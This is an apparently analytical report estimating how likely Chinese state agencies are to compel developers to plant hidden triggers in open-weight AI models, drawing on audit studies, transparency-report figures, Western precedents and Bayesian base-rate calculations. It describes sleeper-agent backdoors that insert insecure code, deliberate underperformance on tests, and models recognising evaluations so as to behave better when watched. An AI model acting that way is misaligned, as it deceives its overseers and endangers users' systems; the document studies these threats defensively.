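The method also has problems. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, of which only 1,016 could be scored for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If a model refuses some prompts more than others, the code that remains is not a fair sample. The appendix also states that the Chinese models refused tasks directed against China, and accepted identical ones directed against Russia, "in all cases". That cannot be right, because the company's own chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the China-related tasks. The contrast with Russia may still be real, and if so it would be good evidence of political training.

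A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online rather than running downloaded copies, although the report lists locally hosted models among its test conditions. If the models were online, the host's filters or instructions may have affected the answers, which would make the results weaker evidence about the weights.

Two outside researchers commented on the study to Fox News. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the published evidence did not support the causal claims, and that a real government employee would be unlikely to mention their affiliation in the prompt. Lennart Heim, formerly of RAND, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that developers had deliberately planted these triggers. Heim also thought the likely cause was training to follow the Party line.

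Heim partly answered Olejnik's objection about unnatural prompts. Coding agents now read whole projects, and the licence notice at the top of a file often names the agency or company that owns the code. The model's input could therefore identify its user even if nobody typed the name, and a deliberate trigger could use the same information.

### What the House committees found

In April 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models told Airbnb that companies adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In November the committees made the more careful finding that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

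According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees support this finding with independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. CrowdStrike described the same effect. The committees also cite evidence that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that someone could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is a serious danger, but any user could cause it, whether or not the maker had hidden an instruction in the model.

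Bot Mutiny, Smalley and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) mention no confirmed case of a planted trigger in the committees' public findings. A proven backdoor would have been the chairmen's best argument for their proposed ban, so it would very probably have led the coverage. Its absence is some evidence that the committees had no case they could publish. However, they also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may know of a case they could not disclose.

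The committees learned much more about how widely companies use these models. Airbnb uses customized Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognized it. The extent of use affects how much damage a trigger could do and how many people might notice one, but it is not evidence that anybody planted one.

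The investigators also found Chinese military buyers using the same families of models. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training centre required DeepSeek, IANS reports, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers for a network cut off from the internet. This is weak evidence against crude sabotage triggered by a common word, since Chinese officers might trigger it themselves. It offers little evidence against a trigger known only to the MSS, or one that the developer left out of the army's copy.

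### How often testers find planted behaviour

A tester can find a trigger by watching how a model behaves only if the test prompts include that trigger. CrowdStrike admits that political biases were to some extent "easy to anticipate". If the trigger were instead a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities. A test as large as CrowdStrike's that tried a different sequence in each prompt would have about one chance in four billion of hitting the trigger.

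Researchers therefore plant behaviours in models and measure how often others can find them. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic later found that a simple detector reading the model's internal activity could rank a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But the detector worked only after someone had entered a triggered prompt, so it could raise an alarm during use but could not help anyone find the trigger beforehand.

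In an Anthropic exercise published in 2025, three of four teams discovered the hidden objective a model had learned. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could examine its weights and training data. People who test a Chinese open-weight model have the weights but not the training data, so their access falls between the two. The exercise also concerned a general tendency that showed up in many conversations, whereas a rarely used trigger leaves investigators much less evidence.

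Testers did worse in another exercise, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones did. A model that deliberately writes insecure code is also underperforming, so this exercise tested for something closer to what an attacker targeting a software company would want to hide.

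In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches a model's weights for a trigger that isn't known in advance. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. It worked best on triggers that always produce the same output and less well on those that produce varied behaviour, such as different insecure code each time.

The chance of detecting tampering can therefore reasonably be estimated at anywhere from near zero to near certainty, depending on the trigger and on what the tester can see. For an unknown, rarely used trigger in a very large model, the evidence suggests the chance is low. A clean result should lower the estimated probability of tampering only to the extent that the test was likely to detect it.

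Tests of behaviour may also be getting less reliable for a reason unrelated to Beijing. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test even if nobody trained it to hide anything.

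### What Beijing asked of developers in 2026

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and others about restricting access to the country's most advanced models, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). The officials were also considering national security charges against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing considered limiting overseas access, and those reports may well come from the same source.

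One motive is that these models are getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might "make the same calculation as the US" and decide that such models are too dangerous to release openly. But ten days after the first reports, Xi Jinping publicly called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi also asked for security and "controllability" in that speech, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. It evidently accepted the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

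The reported requests concern who may use or copy a model, and none was for a company to secretly alter one. This is weak evidence about secret requests, because reporters are likely to hear about a policy discussed with several large companies but unlikely to hear about a private request to one engineer. The meetings do confirm that security officials and AI developers already have a reason to talk.

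Beijing's wider strategy could give it reasons both to plant backdoors and to avoid them. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy want cheap exports to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The discovery of a backdoor would wreck that plan, but a hidden one would become more valuable with every foreign company that adopted the model. Chinese leaders surely know that such backdoors are possible. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) argues that they fear developers could plant them in foreign AI, and that the demands they place on their own companies reflect this fear.

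If Beijing restricts releases, foreign customers who want the best Chinese models would probably have to use them through the developers' servers. They would then be sending their data to a company in China, and foreign laboratories could no longer examine the weights or be sure that a model had not changed since they tested it.

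## What the record can show about frequency

In the second half of 2025, authorities in mainland China asked Apple for customer data about 1,800 times, and Apple supplied some data in 92% of cases. There is no comparable figure for orders to alter a product, and there may have been no such orders. Each kind of compelled act should be counted separately, because a single rate of "compulsion" would mostly measure tax inquiries and other routine requests.

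### What companies publish

Apple publishes the most detailed figures. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that seems to have copied Apple's format, lists 189 requests from mainland China for 2022 (Xiaomi, 2023). Microsoft's *Government Requests for Content Removal Report* and Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* cover removals.

| Company and period | What Chinese authorities wanted | Requests | Company complied, at least partly |
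|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, July–December 2025 | Device records | 1,260 (422,030 devices) | 94% |
| Apple, July–December 2025 | Payment records | 109 | 83% |
| Apple, July–December 2025 | Account data | 441 (2,461 accounts) | 88% |
| Xiaomi, 2022 | Account data | 150 (2,778 accounts) | 96% |
| Xiaomi, 2022 | Device and payment records | 39 | 77% |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | Content removal | 384 | 91% |
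| Apple, 2025 | App removal | 196 apps removed | Not published |

Apple challenged or rejected fewer than 1% of Chinese requests for account data, compared with 18% of American ones. It also challenged or rejected fewer than 1% of British requests, so a high rate of compliance does not by itself show unusual deference to Beijing.

From mid-2013 to mid-2017, Chinese authorities made 176 requests to Apple, which gave them no account content, such as emails and photos, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Tencent says it can’t withhold requested data from China’s enforcers*. In the second half of 2025, Apple gave them content in 293 of 441 cases. In between, it had moved Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a data centre in mainland China. It also put the encryption keys in China and made a Chinese company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), the legal owner of the data, according to Fortune's (2021) account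 of a New York Times investigation. Apple reportedly believes that this arrangement protects it from American laws against handing over the data. The new location and owner probably explain more of the change than any greater willingness by Apple to help.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of how many people they affect. TechNode (2020) reports that 25 Chinese requests covered nearly 15,700 Apple accounts in the first half of 2019, an average of more than 600 accounts per request. In late 2025, the average was below six.

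Counts of removals can also mislead. Apple removed 1,307 apps at China's demand in 2024 and 196 in 2025, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. But 1,131 of the apps removed in 2024 were games without a licence, so a change in how officials policed games could explain nearly all of the drop. China's removal requests to Microsoft also fell, from 709 in the second half of 2024 to 384 a year later. Neither count includes material that a company removes without being asked, and Fortune describes Apple as censoring apps "proactively" in China.

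### What the counts omit

The figures for data requests are best read as minimums because they may omit requests made to GCBD. Chinese authorities who want iCloud data ask GCBD directly, according to Table.Media's summary of the New York Times investigation. Apple says its contractors must apply the same standards as it does, but it does not specify in its report whether the totals include those requests.

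Secret orders leave a larger gap in the record. Apple discloses that it received between 500 and 999 American foreign-intelligence orders for content in the second half of 2025, covering at least 77,500 accounts. It reports no equivalent figure for China. Chinese intelligence agencies may have made no such requests, or Apple may have counted them with other requests or been unable to disclose them. American companies could not publish figures for secret orders until 2014, when the government agreed to let them after Microsoft and others sued, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. A Chinese company would be unlikely to win such a lawsuit.

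Xiaomi's totals look too low to be complete. *Transparency with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, compares the 172 requests that Xiaomi reported from China, Hong Kong and Macau in all of 2020 with the 1,329 that Apple received in six months. CSIS suggests that Xiaomi may have left out national security cases, or that some requests never reached the staff who compiled the report. Requests that officers make in person, without paperwork, would be especially easy to miss. Xiaomi's *Transparency* page lists no report for any year after 2022.

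TikTok's count of zero requests from China is weak evidence that Chinese authorities rarely make them. Chinese regulators asked it to remove nothing in the first half of 2024, Social Media Today reports, and it received no Chinese requests for user data in the second half of 2019. But TikTok does not serve mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app called Douyin, according to Digital Trends. TikTok's *Information Requests Report* (2023) also counts only requests from law enforcement agencies. If a security officer asked ByteDance's engineers in Beijing for a foreign user's data, the request might never appear in TikTok's figures.

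A TikTok representative told Canadian MPs that the company would "certainly disclose" any request from the Chinese government, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Responding to a €530 million fine from Ireland's data protection regulator, TikTok also said it had "never received a request" from Chinese authorities for European users' data (Fortune, 2025). The regulator noted that TikTok had long denied storing European data in China, then reported that some was stored there (Duball, *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*). The correction shows that TikTok's assurances can be wrong even about what is on its own servers, though it does not suggest that officials obtained the data.

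The record contains fewer figures for the other two acts. MIIT does not publish the number of flaws that companies report to it. The closest figure is the minimum of 1,955 flaws a year that security companies have committed to supply to the MSS's database. The record has no figures for covert product changes. Apple sorts requests into 17 categories, none of which would reveal an order to alter a product, although Britain gave Apple such an order in 2025.

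### Why the known cases are unrepresentative

Apple received roughly 1,300 to 1,800 Chinese requests in each of the two half-years mentioned above. If the rest of the past decade was similar, the total is around 30,000 for one company. The public knows the details of only a handful of Chinese demands for data from any company over two decades. The chance that the details of any one demand become public must therefore be far below one in a thousand.

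The few cases that become public are unusual. The Zoom case came to light through activists and prosecutors in the United States, Yahoo's through a journalist's trial, and i-Soon's through a leak. Cases involving American companies or dissidents are therefore over-represented. When a Chinese company gives the police a Chinese suspect's records, usually no outsider has both a reason to complain and the means to investigate.

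Refusals are hidden too. Companies rarely challenge the government in public, a Georgetown University researcher told the South China Morning Post (*Chinese tech firms can’t win trust in the West*). We therefore cannot tell from known cases how often companies resist a demand that would really hurt them.

The bias is worse for covert product changes because successful ones go unnoticed. Investigators found GoldenSpy because it made suspicious connections from a customer's computer, and a less conspicuous program might still be running. The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy changes, so an analyst who looks only for similar ones will miss those that are better hidden.

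A list of accusations also includes some false ones. American officials, security companies and journalists all have something to gain from exposing a Chinese backdoor, and some have described ordinary bad security as one. Nobody knows whether these false accusations outnumber the real backdoors missing from the list.

### When silence is evidence

The absence of known cases is evidence against tampering only if tampering would probably have become known. How strong this evidence is depends on how many changes are assumed to have been made, how many people would have known about them, and how long outsiders have had to look for them.

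Suppose each covert change has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of surfacing within a few years, independently of the others. If the state had ordered 50 changes, the chance that all of them would stay hidden would be about 0.5%. If it had ordered only one, the chance would be 90%. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore good evidence against a routine programme of rigging Chinese exports, even if each operation is well concealed, but poor evidence against one or two carefully chosen operations.

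The number of people involved matters for the same reason. An order requiring a team as large as Pinduoduo's at each of several AI companies would be hard to keep secret for long, especially since some team members would later work abroad. If the order needed only three people at one company, it might never become public.

Fewer than one in a thousand data requests becomes public, so the absence of a report is almost no evidence that a request wasn't made. For example, we would expect to see no report of the MSS obtaining a particular foreign company's chat logs from DeepSeek, whether or not it had obtained them.

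### Three changes ordered or arranged by Western governments

Western history offers some evidence on how long covert changes stay hidden. The longest-running known case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West German intelligence bought the company in 1970. Its founder had reached an informal understanding with American intelligence as early as 1951 (National Security Archive, 2020). More than 120 countries bought the company's rigged machines (DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*).

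The Daily Beast reports that the West Germans left in the early 1990s because they feared exposure, and that the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018. Proof became public only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published details from a secret CIA history.

That was 50 years after the purchase, but people had suspected the company for much of that time. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) describes the rigging as old news and the documents as new. Iran had arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, and the Baltimore Sun reported on the rigging in 1995. According to SecurityWeek, Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company but did not tell the Swiss government. The Swiss Parliament (2020) found that the government learned of the affair only in November 2019.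 Many customers kept buying through decades of rumours, so unproven suspicion may do little to end an operation.

The case of RSA, an American security company, is closer to an AI backdoor. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and someone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2004 RSA began using a generator called Dual EC in a toolkit it sold to other software makers. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the generator might hold a matching secret number that made its output predictable, but they could not show that anyone held it. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), indicated that the agency had planted the weakness, and RSA told its customers to stop using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that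 the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken its products.

Experts could see the possible backdoor after three years, but connecting it to the state took nine years and a major leak. Someone who finds suspicious behaviour in a model's weights could also struggle to connect it to a state.

Britain's order to Apple became public much faster. In January 2025 the government ordered the company to provide a way to read iCloud backups protected by its strongest optional encryption, including those of users outside Britain. The law forbade Apple to reveal the order. The Washington Post reported it about a month later, and within weeks Apple had stopped offering that encryption in Britain rather than build a way to read the backups. Apple also challenged the order before a tribunal, which refused to let the government keep the basic facts of the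 case secret.

The delays of fifty years, nine years and one month before disclosure probably reflect how willing each company was. Intelligence agencies owned Crypto AG, the NSA was paying RSA, and Apple objected and could withdraw the feature. More people have a reason to leak when a company is unwilling, but an unwilling Chinese company would have no comparable tribunal, and talking to journalists would be much more dangerous. An order to such a company could easily stay hidden for longer than Britain's order to Apple did.

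We also cannot tell from three cases how often Western governments do this. Until 2016, a 1984 British law let any cabinet minister secretly order a telecoms company to do, or not do, almost anything in the interests of national security. When the official who oversaw interception was asked to review these orders, there seemed to be no complete central record of them.

### How the answer depends on the comparison

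A base rate is how often something happens in comparable cases. It depends on the reference class, which is the set of cases treated as comparable. Analysts who disagree about Chinese models often use different reference classes without saying so.

The broadest reference class is Chinese companies that have received any request from the state. Nearly every large company receives one every year, so the base rate is close to 100%. Almost all of these requests are for data or content removal, but people who infer from the National Intelligence Law that a model has been tampered with are in effect using this class.

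A narrower class is Chinese companies asked to alter products for export. This excludes GoldenSpy, one of the five possible cases listed earlier, because the tax software was for use inside China. Four possible cases remain, none of them confirmed. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many companies could have been cases and for how long, usually counted in firm-years (one company observed for one year). If 200 Chinese exporters were worth an intelligence service's attention over 15 years, there were 3,000 firm-years, and the rate of known cases is between zero and 1 per 750 firm-years. If only 20 were, and all four cases were among them, the upper figure rises to 1 per 75. The number of exporters is a guess, and changing it affects the estimate as much as deciding whether to believe Bloomberg's sources.

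The third possible class is covert product changes by any state through its own vendors. None of the usual examples fits that description exactly. The CIA bought Crypto AG, a foreign company, the NSA paid RSA, an American one, and Britain gave an order to Apple, a foreign company that did not carry it out. These cases better illustrate that democratic governments also try to get into commercial products when they expect to gain enough.

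Rates in this class depend heavily on whether one counts how often companies become compromised or how long they stay compromised. Suppose ten companies had each sold cipher machines to foreign governments for 50 years, or 500 firm-years in total. Crypto AG became compromised only once, a rate of 1 in 500 firm-years. But it then sold rigged machines for almost half a century, so a customer who picked a company and a year at random would have had about a one in ten chance of choosing a rigged supplier. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs the second kind of figure, because a backdoor planted two versions ago may still be there.

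| Reference class | Known cases | Illustrative rate per firm-year | Main problem as a guide to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies asked for anything | Thousands of requests a year | Close to 100% | Almost all are for data or removals |
| Chinese companies asked to alter exports | None confirmed, four possible | 0 to 1 in 75 | Few cases, and an unknown number stay hidden |
| Any state's covert changes to products | Crypto AG and RSA, plus the order to Apple | 1 in 500 for a new change; 1 in 10 for a rigged supplier | Chosen because they are famous; different governments and methods |

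### Which comparison fits a model best

Chinese exporters are the best starting point for estimating the risk to a model. They deal with the same agencies as AI developers, find it just as hard to refuse them, and stand to lose foreign customers if caught tampering. The Western cases are more useful for correcting that estimate. They suggest that a covert change can stay hidden for years, and that intelligence services concentrate on the few products that many valuable targets use. A leading model built into the software of thousands of American companies resembles Crypto AG's machines more than it resembles an average Chinese export.

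Open-weight models still differ from routers in ways that could make tampering more or less attractive. A cautious intelligence service should be less interested in tampering with published weights because, unlike the Huawei update in Australia, they go to everyone and cannot be recalled. But a backdoor in a model may be harder to find, because an inspector cannot read weights the way they can read a router's code. Dual EC is the better comparison for this difficulty, since anyone could examine its design but only someone with the secret number could use the backdoor.

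A model that the developer runs on its own servers fits the exporter class much better, because the developer can change it at any time, for a single customer, and then change it back. Estimates based on telecoms equipment should therefore apply better to DeepSeek's online service than to its published weights.

The short history of these models limits every comparison. Most of the widely used Chinese open-weight models date from 2023 or later. If ten developers have published them for three years each, that makes only 30 firm-years. Even at 1 in 75, the highest of the rates for Chinese exporters, we would expect fewer than one case so far, and any case could easily still be secret. We would therefore expect no confirmed cases at any rate in that range, so their absence doesn't help us choose between the rates.

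## From the record to a probability of tampering

An analyst can estimate the probability of tampering from this record in four steps: count the cases among Chinese exporters, adjust the rate for the differences between hardware and AI models, determine what clean test results for models rule out, and update the estimate for the particular model someone wants to use. Most of the inputs have to be guesses, so any number in the example without a source is illustrative.

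### The event and the chain behind it

This section estimates the probability that, in a given year, the Chinese state compels a developer or one of its employees to secretly alter a model's training or weights, and the developer then publishes weights that still carry the change. The estimate excludes censorship under published rules, voluntary help, backdoors planted by hackers or infiltrators, and tampering by third parties after release. The total chance that a downloaded file contains a backdoor is therefore higher than the estimate.

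The natural unit for this probability is the firm-year, because an order goes to a company or its staff and may affect any number of files. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the technology research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, an average of about 95 each. If an order led to tampering with only one of a developer's 95 models, the chance that a randomly picked model was tampered with would be 1/95 of the chance that any of them was. If the order affected training data that all 95 shared, the two chances would be the same.

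For the event to happen, an agency must want a backdoor in the developer's models, ask for it and be obeyed, and the change must survive until release. The probability is the product of these four links, each estimated on the assumption that the previous ones have happened:

P(tampering) = P(wants) × P(asks) × P(obeyed) × P(survives)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agency wants a backdoor in a particular developer's models in a given year. Suppose also that, when it wants one, it asks the developer 20% of the time, since it can often hack the target directly or exploit an accidental flaw. If the developer obeys 60% of those requests, which allows for quiet bargaining like that used by Alibaba and Tencent to protect their credit data, and the change survives later training and escapes other engineers' notice 70% of the time, the chance of successful tampering is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7,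 or 0.84% a year.

It is better to use a best guess for each link and vary the guesses afterwards than to choose a cautious number for each, because the caution multiplies. Inputs of 20%, 40%, 90% and 90% would not look absurd individually, but together they would give 6.5%, nearly eight times as high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that multiplying upper limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level that each limit was meant to have.

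Outsiders cannot check each link separately, because an agency's wishes and a company's refusals both stay secret. But they sometimes see an altered product, which exists only if all four links held. Counting such products therefore helps estimate the probability of the whole chain, but only for hardware and ordinary software, not for AI models.

### Step 1: count the cases

NASA's *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* gives the formula (k + 0.5)/E for estimating the rate of rare equipment failures, where k is the number of failures and E is the total running time. For tampering, k is the number of cases and E is the number of firm-years. The 0.5 comes from a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption when there is little other information. It keeps the estimate above zero even when nobody has confirmed a case.

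Suppose 40 Chinese exporters were worth an intelligence service's attention over 15 years, for a total of 600 firm-years. No case passed the strict test, so k is 0 and the estimated rate, (k + 0.5)/600, is 0.08% a year. Four exporter cases passed the lenient test. If each has an even chance of being real, k is 2 and the rate is 0.42%. Even odds are generous, given how little public evidence supports the stories about Supermicro's circuit boards and the solar inverters.

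Both figures count only known cases, and outsiders can see little of the exporters' conduct. If a real case has only a 10% chance of having surfaced by now, dividing the figures by 0.1 gives estimated rates of 0.83% and 4.2% a year for all cases. At that probability, 600 firm-years provide about as much information as 60 firm-years in which every case became public.

The lower figure depends heavily on the prior. With no cases, the numerator is just the 0.5 from the prior. Another common prior would make it 1 and double the result to 1.7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that nobody has yet observed, points out that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results.

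The higher figure has a different weakness, because dividing by the surfacing probability also magnifies false accusations. If neither of the two cases happened, the estimate of 20 acts of tampering rests entirely on false accusations. The division is valid only for real cases, so an analyst who doubts the four accusations should lower k before dividing.

### Step 2: transfer the rate to models

The exporters' rate comes from products such as phone-network equipment. Published weights should be less attractive to tamper with, because they reach everyone and leave permanent evidence. Without an update channel, the agency also cannot repair a faulty trigger, send it only to a chosen customer, or withdraw it when an operation ends.

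The number of copies adds to the risk that tampering would be discovered. In March 2026, the USCC counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Any of their makers might notice something odd, and further training could weaken the trigger or make it misfire.

Those derivatives also extend the trigger's reach. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A target that tries to avoid Chinese models might therefore still be running one. But the agency would find it just as hard to know which products carried its trigger, so reaching a particular target this way would depend partly on luck.

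Two other differences make tampering more attractive: testers are unlikely to find an unknown, rarely used trigger in a very large model, and companies increasingly use models as agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) notes that an agent can choose an outside address and send data there, whereas a model that only chats can disclose information only through its answers. A trigger is therefore much more useful to an attacker in a coding agent with access to a company's systems than in a chatbot that answers guests' questions.

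The chain can turn these arguments into a number. Suppose the permanent evidence and the lack of control make an agency only 40% as likely to want a backdoor in published weights as in a router, and half as likely to ask for one. Suppose also that developers are 70% as likely to obey, since discovery could ruin them abroad, and that the change is 70% as likely to survive training. Multiplying these makes tampering about a tenth as likely as with a router. An analyst more persuaded by the opposing arguments might double the first link and keep the other three the same as for a router, which would make tampering twice as likely.

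Multiplying the lower rate from the first step by 0.1 and the higher one by 2 gives a range of 0.08% to 8.3% a year, about a hundredfold spread. Both the rates and the multipliers are guesses, so the range is not a confidence interval. The top could also be higher. Someone who thinks the most widely used Chinese model is as tempting a target as Crypto AG's cipher machines were could defend a multiplier of 5 instead of 2, which would raise it to 21%.

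I have no better anchor inside the range than its middle.

 On a ratio scale the middle is 0.83% a year, ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top.

### Step 3: work out what clean tests rule out

Suppose auditors examine 50 Chinese releases for hidden triggers and find none. Vets face the same problem when they test a herd and find no disease. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, a study of a brain disease in sheep and goats, uses "design prevalence" to mean the level of infection that a testing programme would very probably have detected. If that level is 10% and no animal tests positive, up to 10% of the animals could still have the disease.

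For models, let θ be the share of releases that carry a compelled change, and let d be the detection probability, the chance that an audit finds the change if it is there. One audit of a random release then finds something with probability dθ, and n independent audits all come back clean with probability (1 − dθ)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of θ at which a completely clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

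(1 − dθ)^n = 0.05, so θ = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/d

With perfect detection and 50 clean releases, the bound is 5.8%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons that gives nearly the same result. After n operations without a complication, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 releases.

The bound rises quickly as d, the chance that an audit detects a backdoor, falls. It is 6.5% if d is 0.9 and 58% if d is 0.1. If d is 0.01, there is no bound, because all 50 audits would come back clean 61% of the time even if every model had a backdoor.

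The value of d depends on the auditor's method. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean models, and it flagged every backdoor in the study. An outside auditor would struggle to repeat this on DeepSeek's main model, because nobody outside the company has a version that is known to be clean. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a detector that picked out all eight backdoored models in its test. One model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and the detector also reacted strongly to related subjects, so an auditor may need only a rough guess at the trigger's subject. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly found that fragments of a trigger phrase often set off the behaviour.

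Auditors who can only converse with a model have a harder job. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried two such methods on six fine-tuned open-weight models, which hit a trigger in 2.16% and 0.83% of attempts. An auditor can make many attempts, so these per-attempt rates are not d. Over the whole test, at least one method found triggers in five of the six models. Triggers may be harder to find in newer models that can recognize a test.

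The bound also assumes that the 50 results are independent, which they would not be if ten came from each of five developers. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a correction for animals in the same herd. The analyst divides n by a design effect, D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number tested per herd and ρ measures how alike members of a herd are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With ten releases per developer and a ρ of 0.5, D is 5.5, so the 50 releases count as about nine independent ones. They count as five if an order to a developer would affect all its releases, which makes ρ 1, and as one if a single order would go to every developer.

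| How the 50 releases are related | Effective n | Bound if d = 0.9 | Bound if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 6.5% | 58% |
| Partly alike within each developer | 9 | 31% | None |
| Each developer's releases all clean or all altered | 5 | 50% | None |
| All developers under one order | 1 | None | None |

The table is slightly too pessimistic if the same trigger is in all ten of a developer's releases and each audit has an independent chance of finding it. With d at 0.1, ten such audits would catch the trigger 65% of the time, and the bound for five developers would be 69%. But if the auditor's method cannot detect that kind of trigger, repeating it ten times doesn't help.

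The developers' own testing does not provide a large sample either. China Economic Review reports that only 31 of the 857 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and those results may not include a search for hidden triggers. Clean tests can therefore rule out a crude backdoor in most Chinese models, but they cannot distinguish between the top and the bottom of the range from the second step.

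### Step 4: update on the model in question

The range so far is a yearly rate, but a buyer wants to know whether the model on offer contains a change now. A trigger may persist if the developer reuses the altered data in later versions, so tampering from earlier years counts too. At 0.83% a year, two and a half years of possible tampering give a probability of about 2%. This can serve as the prior, the probability of tampering before anyone audits the model.

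Suppose an audit with a d of 0.3 finds nothing. A tampered model would pass it 70% of the time, and a clean one always passes if the audit never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(tampered, given a clean audit) = p(1 − d)/(p(1 − d) + 1 − p) = 0.014/0.994 = 1.4%

The audit lowers the probability of tampering by less than a third. A d of 0.9 would lower it from 2% to 0.2%, while a d of 0.01 would leave it just under 2%.

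A positive result needs just as much care because it can be a false alarm. The weight comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* initially flagged two of six clean models, apparently because the researchers had trained them at a different speed. The false alarms stopped only after the researchers adjusted the method. An auditor who doesn't know exactly how a developer trained its model could easily have the same problem.

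Laboratory tests can make alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, describes test sets in which about half the models contain backdoors. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, 95% of its alarms in such a set are correct. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 2%, only 27% would be. An alarm would still justify a thorough investigation, but a government that announced a Chinese backdoor on that basis alone would probably be wrong.

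### How far Article 7 should move the estimate

The National Intelligence Law may affect the chain in two places, by making a developer more likely to obey and officials more willing to ask. But specialists largely agree that it changed little in practice.

If the law raised the chance of obedience from 60% to 65% and the chance of a request from 20% to 22%, the product of the four links would rise by about a fifth, from 0.84% to 1.0% a year. Even if the law made obedience certain and left the other three links unchanged, the product would be only 1.4% a year. The least likely links in the example are the state's wish for a backdoor and its decision to ask for one, and a duty to obey doesn't create either.

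Some of this effect is already in the exporters' rate, because the law was in force for more than half of the 15 years in the example. Raising the rate again because of Article 7 would count part of the effect twice. The law applies equally to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so it gives no reason to suspect one of them more than another.

The article should matter more to someone who believed that Chinese companies could easily refuse. If that person had put the chance of obedience at 10%, raising it to 60% would multiply the estimate by six. But what happened to companies that displeased officials is better evidence for such a change than the wording of the statute.

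A developer's jurisdiction should affect the prior probability of tampering, because the MSS can detain a manager in Hangzhou much more easily than one in California. Test results should be able to outweigh that prior. Matsuoka treats nationality and jurisdiction as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk. That rule is sensible for inspecting a file, which behaves the same way whoever made it, but it is too strict for estimating how likely a developer is to be compelled.

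### An adversary who adapts

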